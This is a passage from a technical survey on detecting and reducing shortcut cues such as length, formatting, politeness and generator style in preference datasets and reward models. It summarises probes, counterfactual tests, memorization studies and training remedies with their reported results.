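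Gao and colleagues give examples of this pattern from the smaller of their two datasets. In the three easiest pairs, the chosen response is a plain answer, while the rejected one imitates an excited child, with stage directions such as "\*giggle\*" and "\*bounce bounce\*". In one of the three hardest pairs, the chosen response is the childish one, and the rejected response is the single word "Yes". They consider that label a mistake, and removing the pair is probably right. But ranking by held-out loss would place a correctly labelled pair just as low if the childish answer were true and the plain one false.

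## How to test a dataset or reward model for shortcuts

A reward model that relies on a shortcut cue can still score well on held-out pairs, because the cue predicts the label there too. Developers therefore need other tests to find the shortcut. They should first test the data for features that predict the label, which takes fewer resources than testing the model and shows which features to examine in it. They can then check whether the model's scores depend on those features.

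### Content-blind probes

A content-blind probe is a classifier that predicts the label from surface features alone. For each pair, a developer randomizes the order of the two responses so that position doesn't predict the label, then computes how much they differ in length, number of list items, apologies and similar features. The developer fits a logistic regression to part of the data and checks its accuracy on other prompts. On 1,000 held-out pairs, accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance.

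If the probe gets 90% of the labels right, a reward model could do at least as well without judging the target quality. A result near 50% is less informative, because a probe that doesn't count obscenities can't detect an obscenity cue. A probe also can't show that a predictive feature is irrelevant to quality.

The fullest published example is *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which audits the EmoPrefer benchmark. Each video clip in EmoPrefer has two model-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and people chose the more accurate one. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model can check a description against the faces, voices and events in the video.

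The main version has 1,625 pairs with a clear preference. Seven generators wrote the descriptions, and the two descriptions in each pair come from different generators. The researchers gave a logistic regression 18 numbers per pair, which covered only the descriptions' lengths and the names of their generators. They compared it with judges, which were 7-billion-parameter models they had fine-tuned on the same labels. These judges read both descriptions together and pick one, so they are not reward models in the strict sense. The scores below are weighted F1, which is similar to accuracy in percent.

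| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs where the label contradicts the generators' win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge, 12 video frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

The probe did about as well as the judges, and the judge given video and sound did no better than the one given only text, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a model checked anything against the video.

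The judges did not receive the generators' names, but they could work them out. A classifier based on word frequencies identified the generator of a description with 99.5% accuracy, against 14.3% for guessing. The names help predict the labels because the generators' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and always picking the generator that usually wins matches 66% of the labels. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the names, the generator probe's score dropped from 65.5 to 47.3, which confirms that the probe relied on them.

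On the 552 pairs where this rule contradicts the label, the trained judges agreed with the rule 63% to 80% of the time. This is strong evidence of a shortcut only if the labels are fairly reliable, because label noise can produce the same pattern, and each label comes from a single person. Suppose annotators make random mistakes on 20% of pairs. For the rule to match 66% of the labels, the more popular generator must have written the better description in about 77% of pairs. A perfect judge would then agree with the rule on 45% of the pairs where the label contradicts it, because many of those labels are mistakes. If annotators make mistakes on 30% of pairs, this figure rises to 79%.

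More careful labelling would not remove the cue. In an earlier version of EmoPrefer, three annotators agreed on every label, but there were only two generators. Predicting the labels from length alone scored 79.7, as did predicting them from the generator alone.

Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model in which one part of the score could not correlate with length or with the generators' win rates. That part scored 50.5, close to guessing. Either the labels contain little beyond length and win rates that such a model can learn, or the restriction removed real differences in quality along with the style. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility and do not claim that people choose descriptions by style.

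### Training on the start of each response

Another test is to cut off the end of every response and train on what remains. If a reward model learns almost as much from the beginnings as from the full responses, the beginnings contain most of what separates the pairs. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this with three public preference datasets in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on each version of the data and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

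| Dataset | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Cutting responses in half barely lowered overall accuracy on two datasets and raised it on the third, but accuracy in some categories changed much more. On RLHFlow, the gain comes from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while accuracy on chat and safety fell slightly. With only 40% of each Skywork response kept, accuracy rose by about 11 points on reasoning and fell by about 10 on chat. It would be odd if training on solutions without their endings made a model better at judging reasoning, so scores on the reasoning questions may partly depend on a feature that has little to do with whether the solution is right.

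DPO gave a similar result. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2 before training. Training on full Skywork responses raised it to 24.9%, and training on only the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%. Training on only the first quarter brought no gain.

A strong early signal is not necessarily a shortcut. In one example from Qi and colleagues, the question is whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, and each answer states its conclusion in the first sentence, so a reader can judge it there. In harmlessness data, "I'm sorry, but I can't help" also comes first, but it may be a real decision to refuse or just a familiar phrase. Someone has to read the openings to tell which kind of signal they contain.

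Cutting responses by percentage also preserves the length cue, since half of a long response is still longer than half of a short one. Keeping a fixed number of tokens, such as the first 20, works better for generated contrasts. If a model can rank most pairs from those 20 tokens, the prompts have probably produced stock openings.

### From the data to the model

Only tests of the reward model itself can show whether it uses a cue. The model may not use a cue that a probe can use, and its scores can follow a cue that is weak in the data, as they did with length in RLCD's helpfulness pairs.

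The most direct test uses counterfactual pairs, in which one feature changes and the rest stays as fixed as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for five features: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature and had GPT-4o write the answers.

A model asked to add jargon to an answer may also correct its grammar or change its tone. The researchers therefore used the double-rewriting method from *RATE*. A model rewrites the answer with more jargon, then rewrites that version without the jargon. The test compares the two rewrites, so that both contain the other changes the model tends to make when rewriting.

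Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three general language models as judges and four reward models trained on Skywork data. Three people also compared each pair. The researchers report how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

The models chose the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. On average, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from people's more than half the time.

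A reward model's strong preference is not always a mistake, because people may share it. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. But disagreement will be low whenever both strongly prefer lists. If a model and a group of people each picked the list 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on 19% of pairs. The reward models also picked the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. The language models used as judges picked it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

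Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the pairs that the reward models had trained on. When only one response had lists, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, an imbalance that a developer might easily dismiss after running a probe. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models may have magnified small imbalances in the data, or they may have had some of these preferences from earlier training. Training reward models from scratch on balanced data would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

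Rewriting a response to change one feature usually changes others too. In the study's sample rewrite for length, a short sentence about exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. A preference for the longer version could be due to its length, jargon or added information. The human comparisons help because people's choices show whether the extra material made the answer better. With 100 pairs per feature, though, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of 5 points.

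### Pairs with a known right answer

Counterfactual pairs give a clearer result when one response is objectively right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired the same kind of wrong answer first with a concise correct solution, then with a wordy version of that solution. If length did not matter, accuracy would be the same both times. An older model was more accurate when the correct solution was wordy, but several recent ones were less accurate, apparently because their developers had trained them on data selected to prevent a preference for long answers. A developer should therefore check for a preference for short answers as well as for long ones.

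The researchers also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, and the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models followed the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

These tests show that a cue can outweigh correctness, which is more serious than a cue deciding between two equally good answers. They are harder to build for qualities such as tact, which have no answer key. A test for harmlessness can pair a polite harmful answer with a blunt refusal, provided people agree on which is worse.

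### Scores and generator style

Rewriting works for features that a developer can name. A generator's style may consist of hundreds of small habits, so Fein and colleagues measured it through probabilities. They used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For response $y$ to prompt $x$, they computed how probable model $m$ finds the text compared with the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}-\operatorname*{median}_{k\neq m}\frac{\log P_k(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

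Dividing by the number of bytes adjusts for differences in length and in how the models split text into tokens. A high value means the response is unusually typical of model $m$. Apart from this scaling, the measure closely resembles the log ratio of two generators' probabilities, which is the ideal score for pairs labelled by model size.

Fein and colleagues correlated this measure with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, enough to account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked responses.

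Higher scores for text typical of one language model may be partly justified, since that model may write better answers than the others. The test does not hold quality fixed, so it can identify a generator for closer inspection but can't prove that the generator's style causes the scores. A developer could repeat the calculation on responses that people rated as equally good.

Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of the language model they were built from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Fein and colleagues, found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. To test for this, a developer can mix responses from several families and check whether a reward model ranks its own family higher than other reward models do. The comparison with other reward models is needed because a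 family may rank highly simply because its responses are better.

Malik and colleagues found a much larger effect of model family when they used reward models for training. They trained the same policy, an early version of Tülu 3 8B, with 17 reward models. Among reward models from the policy's own lineage, those with middling and high benchmark scores gave similarly good results. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different starting model, even if it scored high on the benchmark. The cause is unclear and may not be a preference for familiar text, but the result means a reward model should also pass these tests on responses from the policy it will train.

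RewardBench 2 includes a test for arbitrary preferences, with 102 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer.

### What reward models memorize

A reward model can also learn individual pairs by heart. Memorized pairs are useful for finding shortcuts, because they are often exceptions to a rule that the model applies elsewhere. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by training the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the chosen response, then

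$$\text{memorization}=\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{pair in training}]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{pair held out}]$$

Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to the right response after training on the pair. If it would assign 90% without training on that pair, general rules already cover the pair. If it would assign only 20%, the pair breaks one of the model's rules, and the model had to memorize it.

People labelled both of these datasets, unlike most of the data discussed above. The PRISM conversation dataset has about 58,000 pairs from 1,396 people, who rated responses by 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. The English part of the Community Alignment dataset has 137,000 pairs, all with responses from a single Llama model. Verhoeven and colleagues kept all of a person's pairs together, so a model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to another.

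A small neural network predicted the reward models' performance from 84 automatically measured features of each response and the datasets' information about the users and models. Shapley values, a standard method, then divided each prediction among these inputs. The table shows the average size of each input group's contribution for PRISM. The groups explained 39% of the variation in memorization.

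| Feature group | Performance on pairs in training | Performance on held-out pairs | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Which model wrote a response mattered most. The reward models gave much higher scores to responses from some generators, mostly the ones that users also liked. When a user preferred the response from a lower-scoring generator, the reward models did somewhat worse on training pairs and much worse on held-out pairs. They had apparently learnt which generators people like and memorized the exceptions, much like the judges in the emotion audit.

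Held-out pairs were also easier for the reward models when the chosen response was longer or did what the user asked. The models had to memorize pairs in which people preferred a refusal or a very short answer, sometimes a single word. This matters for teaching harmlessness, because the calm refusal in the earlier example is both short and unhelpful to the user.

The Community data, whose responses all came from one model, contained a different trace of how it was collected. The reward models memorized pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but nearly all had joined in a second round of recruitment. Batches of synthetic pairs made at different times or with different prompts could leave similar traces.

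The finding on rating gaps is relevant to whether easy pairs teach less. When users strongly preferred one response, the reward models became very confident about the pair if they had trained on it, but were hardly any better on such pairs if they had not. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because a good reward model would use general rules for obvious pairs and memorize only the difficult ones.

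This evidence is weaker than it seems. The training loss for PRISM included the rating gap, so the close fit to large-gap pairs may come partly from the loss. The pattern also appeared in the Community data, where the loss left out the gap, but there the researchers estimated the gap from how much different users agreed about the same responses. If users disagree, the data contain the same pair with opposite labels, and no model can give both labels a high probability. The researchers also trained for three passes, although accuracy on held-out data was best after one, so the result may describe overtrained reward models better than ordinary ones.

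The main models had only 1 billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results. Each pair had only five held-out scores, so the figures for single pairs are noisy, and the feature analysis shows associations, not causes. The method takes a lot of compute, so it makes most sense when less demanding tests disagree, or when a developer suspects a cue but can't name it. There seems to be no comparable study of generated contrasts.

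### A set of contrasts with weaker cues

Contrasting prompts do not always leave an obvious cue in the responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 generated pairs to test whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response with a list of the user's criteria and the rejected one with instructions to avoid them. Annotators rated the chosen response higher on meeting the criteria in all but three pairs, so label noise was close to zero.

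Ma and colleagues checked for shortcuts in three ways. First, they measured word overlap and found that the two responses in a pair shared a fair amount of vocabulary, but chosen responses shared more words with the user's criteria than rejected ones did. Second, they trained content-blind probes on function words such as "the" and "of", and on features such as length and punctuation. These probes reached 61% to 65% accuracy. Third, they had another model paraphrase every response and retested six reward models, whose accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

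Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models do not rely on superficial cues in these pairs. The paraphrase test supports this for exact wording, since a reward model that depended on a few stock phrases should have lost more accuracy. However, a paraphrase can keep a response's length, order and range of topics, and they did not rerun their probes on the paraphrased text. For three of the six reward models, the accuracy before paraphrasing also differs from the benchmark's main results by 5 to 7 points, which is more than any change paraphrasing caused.

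The probes' accuracy is close to that of the reward models, which scored 60% to 68% on the same test. A similar match was the main warning sign in the emotion audit, but it means less here because Ma and colleagues trained the probes on pairs from the benchmark, while the reward models were trained on other data. The reward models may have used general quality instead, since annotators rated the rejected responses about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

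Even so, a style rule that fails on more than a third of pairs is much weaker than one that works on 95% of them. The low label noise also helps if the reward model can detect the target quality. In this benchmark, that quality depends on the user's criteria, which the reward models were not given. A developer training on such pairs would need to supply the criteria, or the model would have to learn from whatever else separated the responses.

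### A test plan for generated contrasts

For a new set of, say, 20,000 generated pairs, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Set aside 1,000 pairs whose prompts and generation instructions appear nowhere in the training set. Have three people label 300 of them without seeing the intended labels, to estimate label noise.
2. Train content-blind probes on length, formatting, tone, refusal phrases and words from the generation prompts. Train a word-frequency classifier as well, and read the words that it relies on most.
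3. Collect pairs in which the strongest cue points to the worse response. If there are fewer than about 200, write or generate more and have people check them. These pairs are the most important test set, because a shortcut lowers accuracy on them.
4. Train the reward model, then train a second one on only the first 20 tokens of each response. If the second does nearly as well on the held-out pairs, read a sample of openings.
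5. For each strong cue, make 200 counterfactual pairs by double rewriting and have people compare them. Include features that looked harmless in step 2, such as jargon, since a reward model can rely on a cue that is weak in the data.
6. If two different models wrote the responses, check whether the scores follow the log ratio of their probabilities among responses of equal quality. Then repeat steps 3 and 5 with responses from the policy that the reward model will train.
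7. If accuracy on the pairs from step 3 is low and no known cue explains it, train on ten subsets, measure memorization and read the pairs with the highest values.

If a probe finds a strong cue but the reward model's scores barely change when the cue is changed, the developer can probably keep the data. If the scores do change even though the probe didn't find the cue, the model's preference for the cue may come from the base model, and changing the pairs alone may not remove it. Low accuracy on the pairs from step 3 is a reason not to use the reward model for training, even if it does well on the other held-out pairs.

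## Building pairs and training methods that weaken the cues

If tests show that a reward model relies on a cue, its developer can change the existing pairs, add pairs that contradict the cue, or change the loss. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on ordinary preference data, and they may not work as well on pairs deliberately generated to differ.

### Changing the pairs

A feature gains no weight from a pair whose responses match on it, so the most direct remedy is to make the two responses more alike. RLCD's matched prompt wording and Olmo 3's length limit both do this slightly, and bridging pairs reduce the contrast. Minimal revision goes further by editing one response to produce the other.

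*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model in training answers a prompt, and a stronger model improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected response and the revision becomes the chosen one. The developer doesn't need to know the cues in advance, but does need a revising model that can find real faults.

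In their experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 Turbo revised the answers. They compared these pairs with three other datasets built on the same prompts by training the same Llama model on each. The first column of figures gives the share of words the two responses in each pair have in common. The others give the best gain after DPO, in percentage points, on two sets of questions from MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers.

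| Chosen and rejected responses | Shared words | First question set | Second question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over Llama's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Two Llama answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| Existing answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because GPT-4 Turbo supplied the better response in both. Pairing Llama's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it helped, while pairing it with a fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer hurt. The fresh answers were good, since fine-tuning Llama on them alone raised its scores by up to 2.45 and 5.05 points. The harm apparently came from the contrast within each pair, which included every difference between the two models.

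With plain DPO, however, revisions did no better than ranked pairs of Llama's own answers. They came out ahead only with a different loss, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call APO-zero. In the notation used earlier for DPO, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_c)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_r)\big)$$

APO-zero uses one term to reward making the chosen response more likely and another to reward making the rejected response less likely. This suits revisions because plain DPO can make both responses less likely when they are similar. With APO-zero, the best gains from revisions were 7.65 and 5.95 points, compared with 4.65 and 5.35 for the ranked Llama answers.

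All these figures come from the best of 18 saved versions of each model, which inflates the results for every method. Averaged over the 18 versions, revisions with APO-zero gained 2.93 and 4.39 points. The experiment did not train a separate reward model, and APO-zero cannot be applied to one directly because it needs the probabilities of a language model. It is therefore still unknown whether minimal revisions give a better reward model.

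### What a rewrite changes by accident

Revision pairs can introduce their own cues. In the example D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give, Llama had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table, and the reviser corrected the count from two to three but also added a remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital. Because the revised answer is labeled as preferred, both changes count as improvements. After DPO on revision pairs, Llama's answers grew by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for the ranked pairs, so the revisions may well have been longer than the originals. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length.

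Reber and colleagues measured an accidental change of this kind. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening letter, but it also corrected the typos. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looks like a preference for consonants. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gave a false effect that grew with the number of typos. The effect was near zero, as it should be, when they compared the two rewrites.

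A CLAIR pair sets an original against a single rewrite, the comparison that failed here. A developer could instead have the reviser improve the answer and then put the fault back into the improved version, so that both sides of the pair are rewrites. Reber and colleagues designed double rewriting for measurement, and no one seems to have tested it for making training pairs. Rewriting each of 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60, so it is cheap enough to try.

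The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the intended change. The first assumption could easily fail for training pairs. If a model lengthens answers when it improves them and shortens them when it makes them worse, a second rewrite leaves the length cue in place.

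### Adding tie pairs

A developer can also keep the original pairs and add others in which the cue doesn't predict which response is chosen. Moya and colleagues add tie pairs, which contain two equally good responses that differ in the cue. They label one response as chosen at random and train on the ties with the ordinary DPO loss. The ties reward the cue as often as they penalize it, so on average they move the model's weight on the cue towards zero.

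How far the weight shrinks depends on the number of ties and on how much their responses differ. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, $v$ the average squared difference in a cue in those pairs, and $v_t$ the same quantity in the ties. If all the cues have the same $v$ and $v_t$ and vary independently, then

$$\frac{\text{cue weight with ties}}{\text{cue weight without ties}}\le\frac{\alpha v}{\alpha v+(1-\alpha)v_t}$$

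If 30% of the pairs are ties and they differ in the cue as much as ordinary pairs do, at most 70% of the weight remains. If the ties differ three times as much, $v_t$ is nine times $v$ and at most 21% remains. A few ties with very large differences in the cue can therefore reduce the weight more than many ties with small differences.

The formula assumes small margins. The margins are larger in the earlier example, where quality favours the chosen response in 70% of pairs and politeness favours it in 95%, but that example is simple enough to solve exactly. The last column gives the probability that the model assigns to the better response when the worse one is more polite.

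| Ties in the training set | Weight on quality | Weight on politeness | Better response, when the worse is politer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 2.94 | 11% |
| 30%, ordinary difference in politeness | 0.61 | 1.40 | 31% |
| 30%, three times the difference | 0.74 | 0.35 | 60% |

Ordinary ties halve the weight on politeness, but the model still follows politeness when it conflicts with quality. Only the extreme ties make the model follow quality instead. The weight on quality also falls somewhat, although in the small-margin theory ties directly affect only the cue.

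Moya and colleagues tested ties on their hotel task, again with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Ties made up 30% of the training set. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value, one with the best irrelevant details and one with the worst. In a weaker version, the irrelevant details still followed the small difference in value. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Details favour the better hotel | Details unrelated to quality | Details favour the worse hotel |
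|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With weak ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With strongly contrasting ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The strong ties recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on pairs like those in training. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties produced about half of the total gain, raising accuracy on reversed details by 11 points. In the earlier simulation with a small neural network, 25% ties raised accuracy on reversed cues from about 25% to about 70%.

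The model still depended somewhat on the details, since a model that ignored them would score the same in all three columns. Oddly, the model did worse with unrelated details than with reversed ones, and Moya and colleagues don't explain why.

Ties are easy to build in the hotel task because a formula gives each hotel's value, but chatbot responses have no such formula. For a known cue, a developer can edit one response to change the cue and trust that its quality stays the same. A developer who only suspects a cue can make edits for several candidates, such as length, tone and formatting. Moya and colleagues say that ties don't need to be exact, but they leave open the problem of how to build them automatically.

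In the example about the former girlfriend's email, polite help and insulting help would tie under the narrow definition of harmlessness, and so would a warm refusal and a blunt one. The second tie is also needed because the first varies tone only among harmful answers, and a real network may learn separate rules for refusals.

### Adding responses to other prompts

RRM, a 2024 method for training more robust reward models, creates ties without editing, by using responses from other prompts. A response written for the prompt is preferred to one written for a different prompt, and two responses that both belong to other prompts tie. A long, neatly formatted answer is therefore chosen under its own prompt but often rejected under another, so length and formatting are much less predictive of which response is preferred. The developer doesn't need a list of cues or a rewriting model.

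Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine the idea with targeted edits in a method called Causally Robust Reward Modeling (CROME). It has four steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. The same model rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. The better version is the chosen response.
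3. Some pairs of answers move to an unrelated question and become ties. In one example, two summaries of a play from 1621 stand beside a question about computer cables.
4. A plain reward model scores the new pairs, and only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about stay in the training set.

The loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is smallest at a margin of zero. It equals the average loss under the random labels that Moya and colleagues use, so the two kinds of tie have the same effect over many pairs.

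Rewriting answers can weaken a cue even when no one has identified it. For a question on global warming, a rewrite for accuracy made the answer longer and a rewrite for concision made it shorter. Both ranked above the original, so length no longer reliably indicates which answer is better.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma 2 9B, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriting model. They tried the Bradley–Terry form and a pairwise form, which takes the two responses together as input. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

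| Test and form of the model | Plain training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Overall, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Hard chat pairs, Bradley–Terry | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety, pairwise | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Safety, Bradley–Terry | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter, pairwise | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

The last row is the most direct evidence about a cue, because a model that preferred longer responses would get all 761 of those pairs wrong. CROME also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 tests that change the surface of a text without changing its meaning, though it did 31 points worse on another.

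Part of the gain probably comes from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good. The overall pairwise score fell from 87.8 to 85.2 when the weaker Gemma 3 27B did the rewriting. That was still above RRM's score, and both trained reward models scored 2 to 3 points higher than the model that had helped train them.

Ties on unrelated questions are risky for harmlessness because they rest on the assumption that an answer loses whatever made it good or bad once the question changes. An answer does lose its relevance, but instructions for breaking into an email account are harmful even as a reply to a question about cables. Labeling them as equal to a polite refusal would teach the reward model to ignore harm as well as tone. RRM lowered the pairwise model's safety score but raised the Bradley–Terry model's, so it's unclear from the benchmark how much this matters. CROME's rewrites may have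 more than made up for any such damage. A developer who wants to teach harmlessness could leave out borrowed responses that are harmful whatever the prompt.

### Lowering the weight of sensitive pairs

The remaining remedies keep the pairs and change how much each one counts. DynaCF, the method of Liu and colleagues, checks during training whether the model's preference in a pair survives a change to the surface. Fixed rules make up to six edited versions of the chosen response. They strip out headings and lists, shorten redundant text, tone down confident or flattering phrases, or delete repetition. Let $m$ be the margin on the original pair and $m_k$ the margin after edit $k$. The pair's sensitivity $s$ and its weight in the loss $w$ are

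$$s=\operatorname{mean}_k\lvert m-m_k\rvert+\mu\cdot(\text{share of edits with }m_k<0),\qquad w=\max(0.1,\,1-s)$$

where $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for edits that reverse the preference. A pair whose margin moves by 0.5 on average, without reversing, counts half as much as one whose margin doesn't move.

Liu and colleagues trained on human-labelled pairs. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. The smaller model's final accuracy is exactly chance, so DynaCF removed its bias towards the wrong response, but the model still could not rank those pairs. The method needs about 12% more computation.

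Running the check before training and fixing the weights at that point lowered accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%, because an untrained reward model hasn't learned the shortcuts that the check is meant to find. Using the edited responses as extra training pairs also gave worse results than using them only for the check.

Lowering the weights of pairs works only if some pairs contradict the cue. In the politeness example, removing the politeness from a chosen response lowers the margin by exactly the weight on politeness. Without the penalty for reversals, training then settles at a politeness weight of about 0.87 instead of 2.94, nearly equal to the 0.85 on quality. The 5% of pairs in which the rejected response is politer keep their full influence, while the others lose most of theirs. If the chosen response were politer in every pair, DynaCF would reduce the weights of all the pairs. With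 no pair to counteract the cue, the model would learn the same shortcut more slowly. Generated contrasts are the data most likely to have such a perfect cue, so they would need added ties or counterexamples first.

### Penalizing listed features

Ye and colleagues put the cues into the loss itself. Their training method is called Preference-based Reward Invariance for Shortcut Mitigation, or PRISM, and has no connection with the PRISM conversation dataset. The developer lists features and a way to measure each. Ye and colleagues counted length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules and had GPT-4o rate others, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. The loss for a batch of pairs is

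$$\mathcal{L}=\operatorname{mean}\big[-\log\sigma(m-\lambda_1K)\big]+\lambda_2\sum_j\operatorname{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $r$ the reward model's score.

$K$ measures how similar the two responses are in the listed features. It is 1 when they match and close to 0 when they differ widely. Subtracting it means that matched pairs need a slightly larger margin to reach the same loss, which increases their influence on training. The increase is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeded 0.1. At a margin of zero, a matched pair gets only about 5% more weight in the gradient than an unmatched one. The second term penalizes any correlation within the batch between the scores and a listed feature, and it probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

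Ye and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on about 796,000 pairs from eight existing datasets, some labeled by humans and some by GPT-4. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a plain Bradley–Terry model of the same size. On RM-Bench, its scores were nearly uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy, while a plain model's scores correlated strongly with length.

The gain is less convincing on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where cues should matter most. The PRISM-trained model scored 46.9% on them, while several other published 8-billion-parameter models scored above 50%. Those models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the loss alone, but removing the correlation with three cues wasn't enough to rank the hard pairs correctly.

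### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Must someone name the cue? | What has to hold quality fixed? | Data in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revisions | No | Nothing, but the reviser must leave the surface alone | Generated revisions |
| Tie training | Yes, or list candidates | A formula for hotels, an editing model for chatbot responses | Generated hotel comparisons |
| RRM | No | The assumption that off-topic responses are equally bad | UltraFeedback |
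| CROME | No, but a model must name the qualities that matter | The same assumption, for its ties | UltraFeedback plus generated rewrites |
| DynaCF | Yes, at least the general kinds | Fixed editing rules | Human-labelled pairs |
| PRISM training method | Yes, with a way to measure it | Nothing, since it edits no text | Mixture of existing datasets |

None of these tests used pairs from contrastive prompting. The closest is the dataset that paired GPT-4 Turbo's answers with Llama's, but revision replaced that contrast rather than repairing it. Scores can't be compared across remedies because the base models and training data differ.

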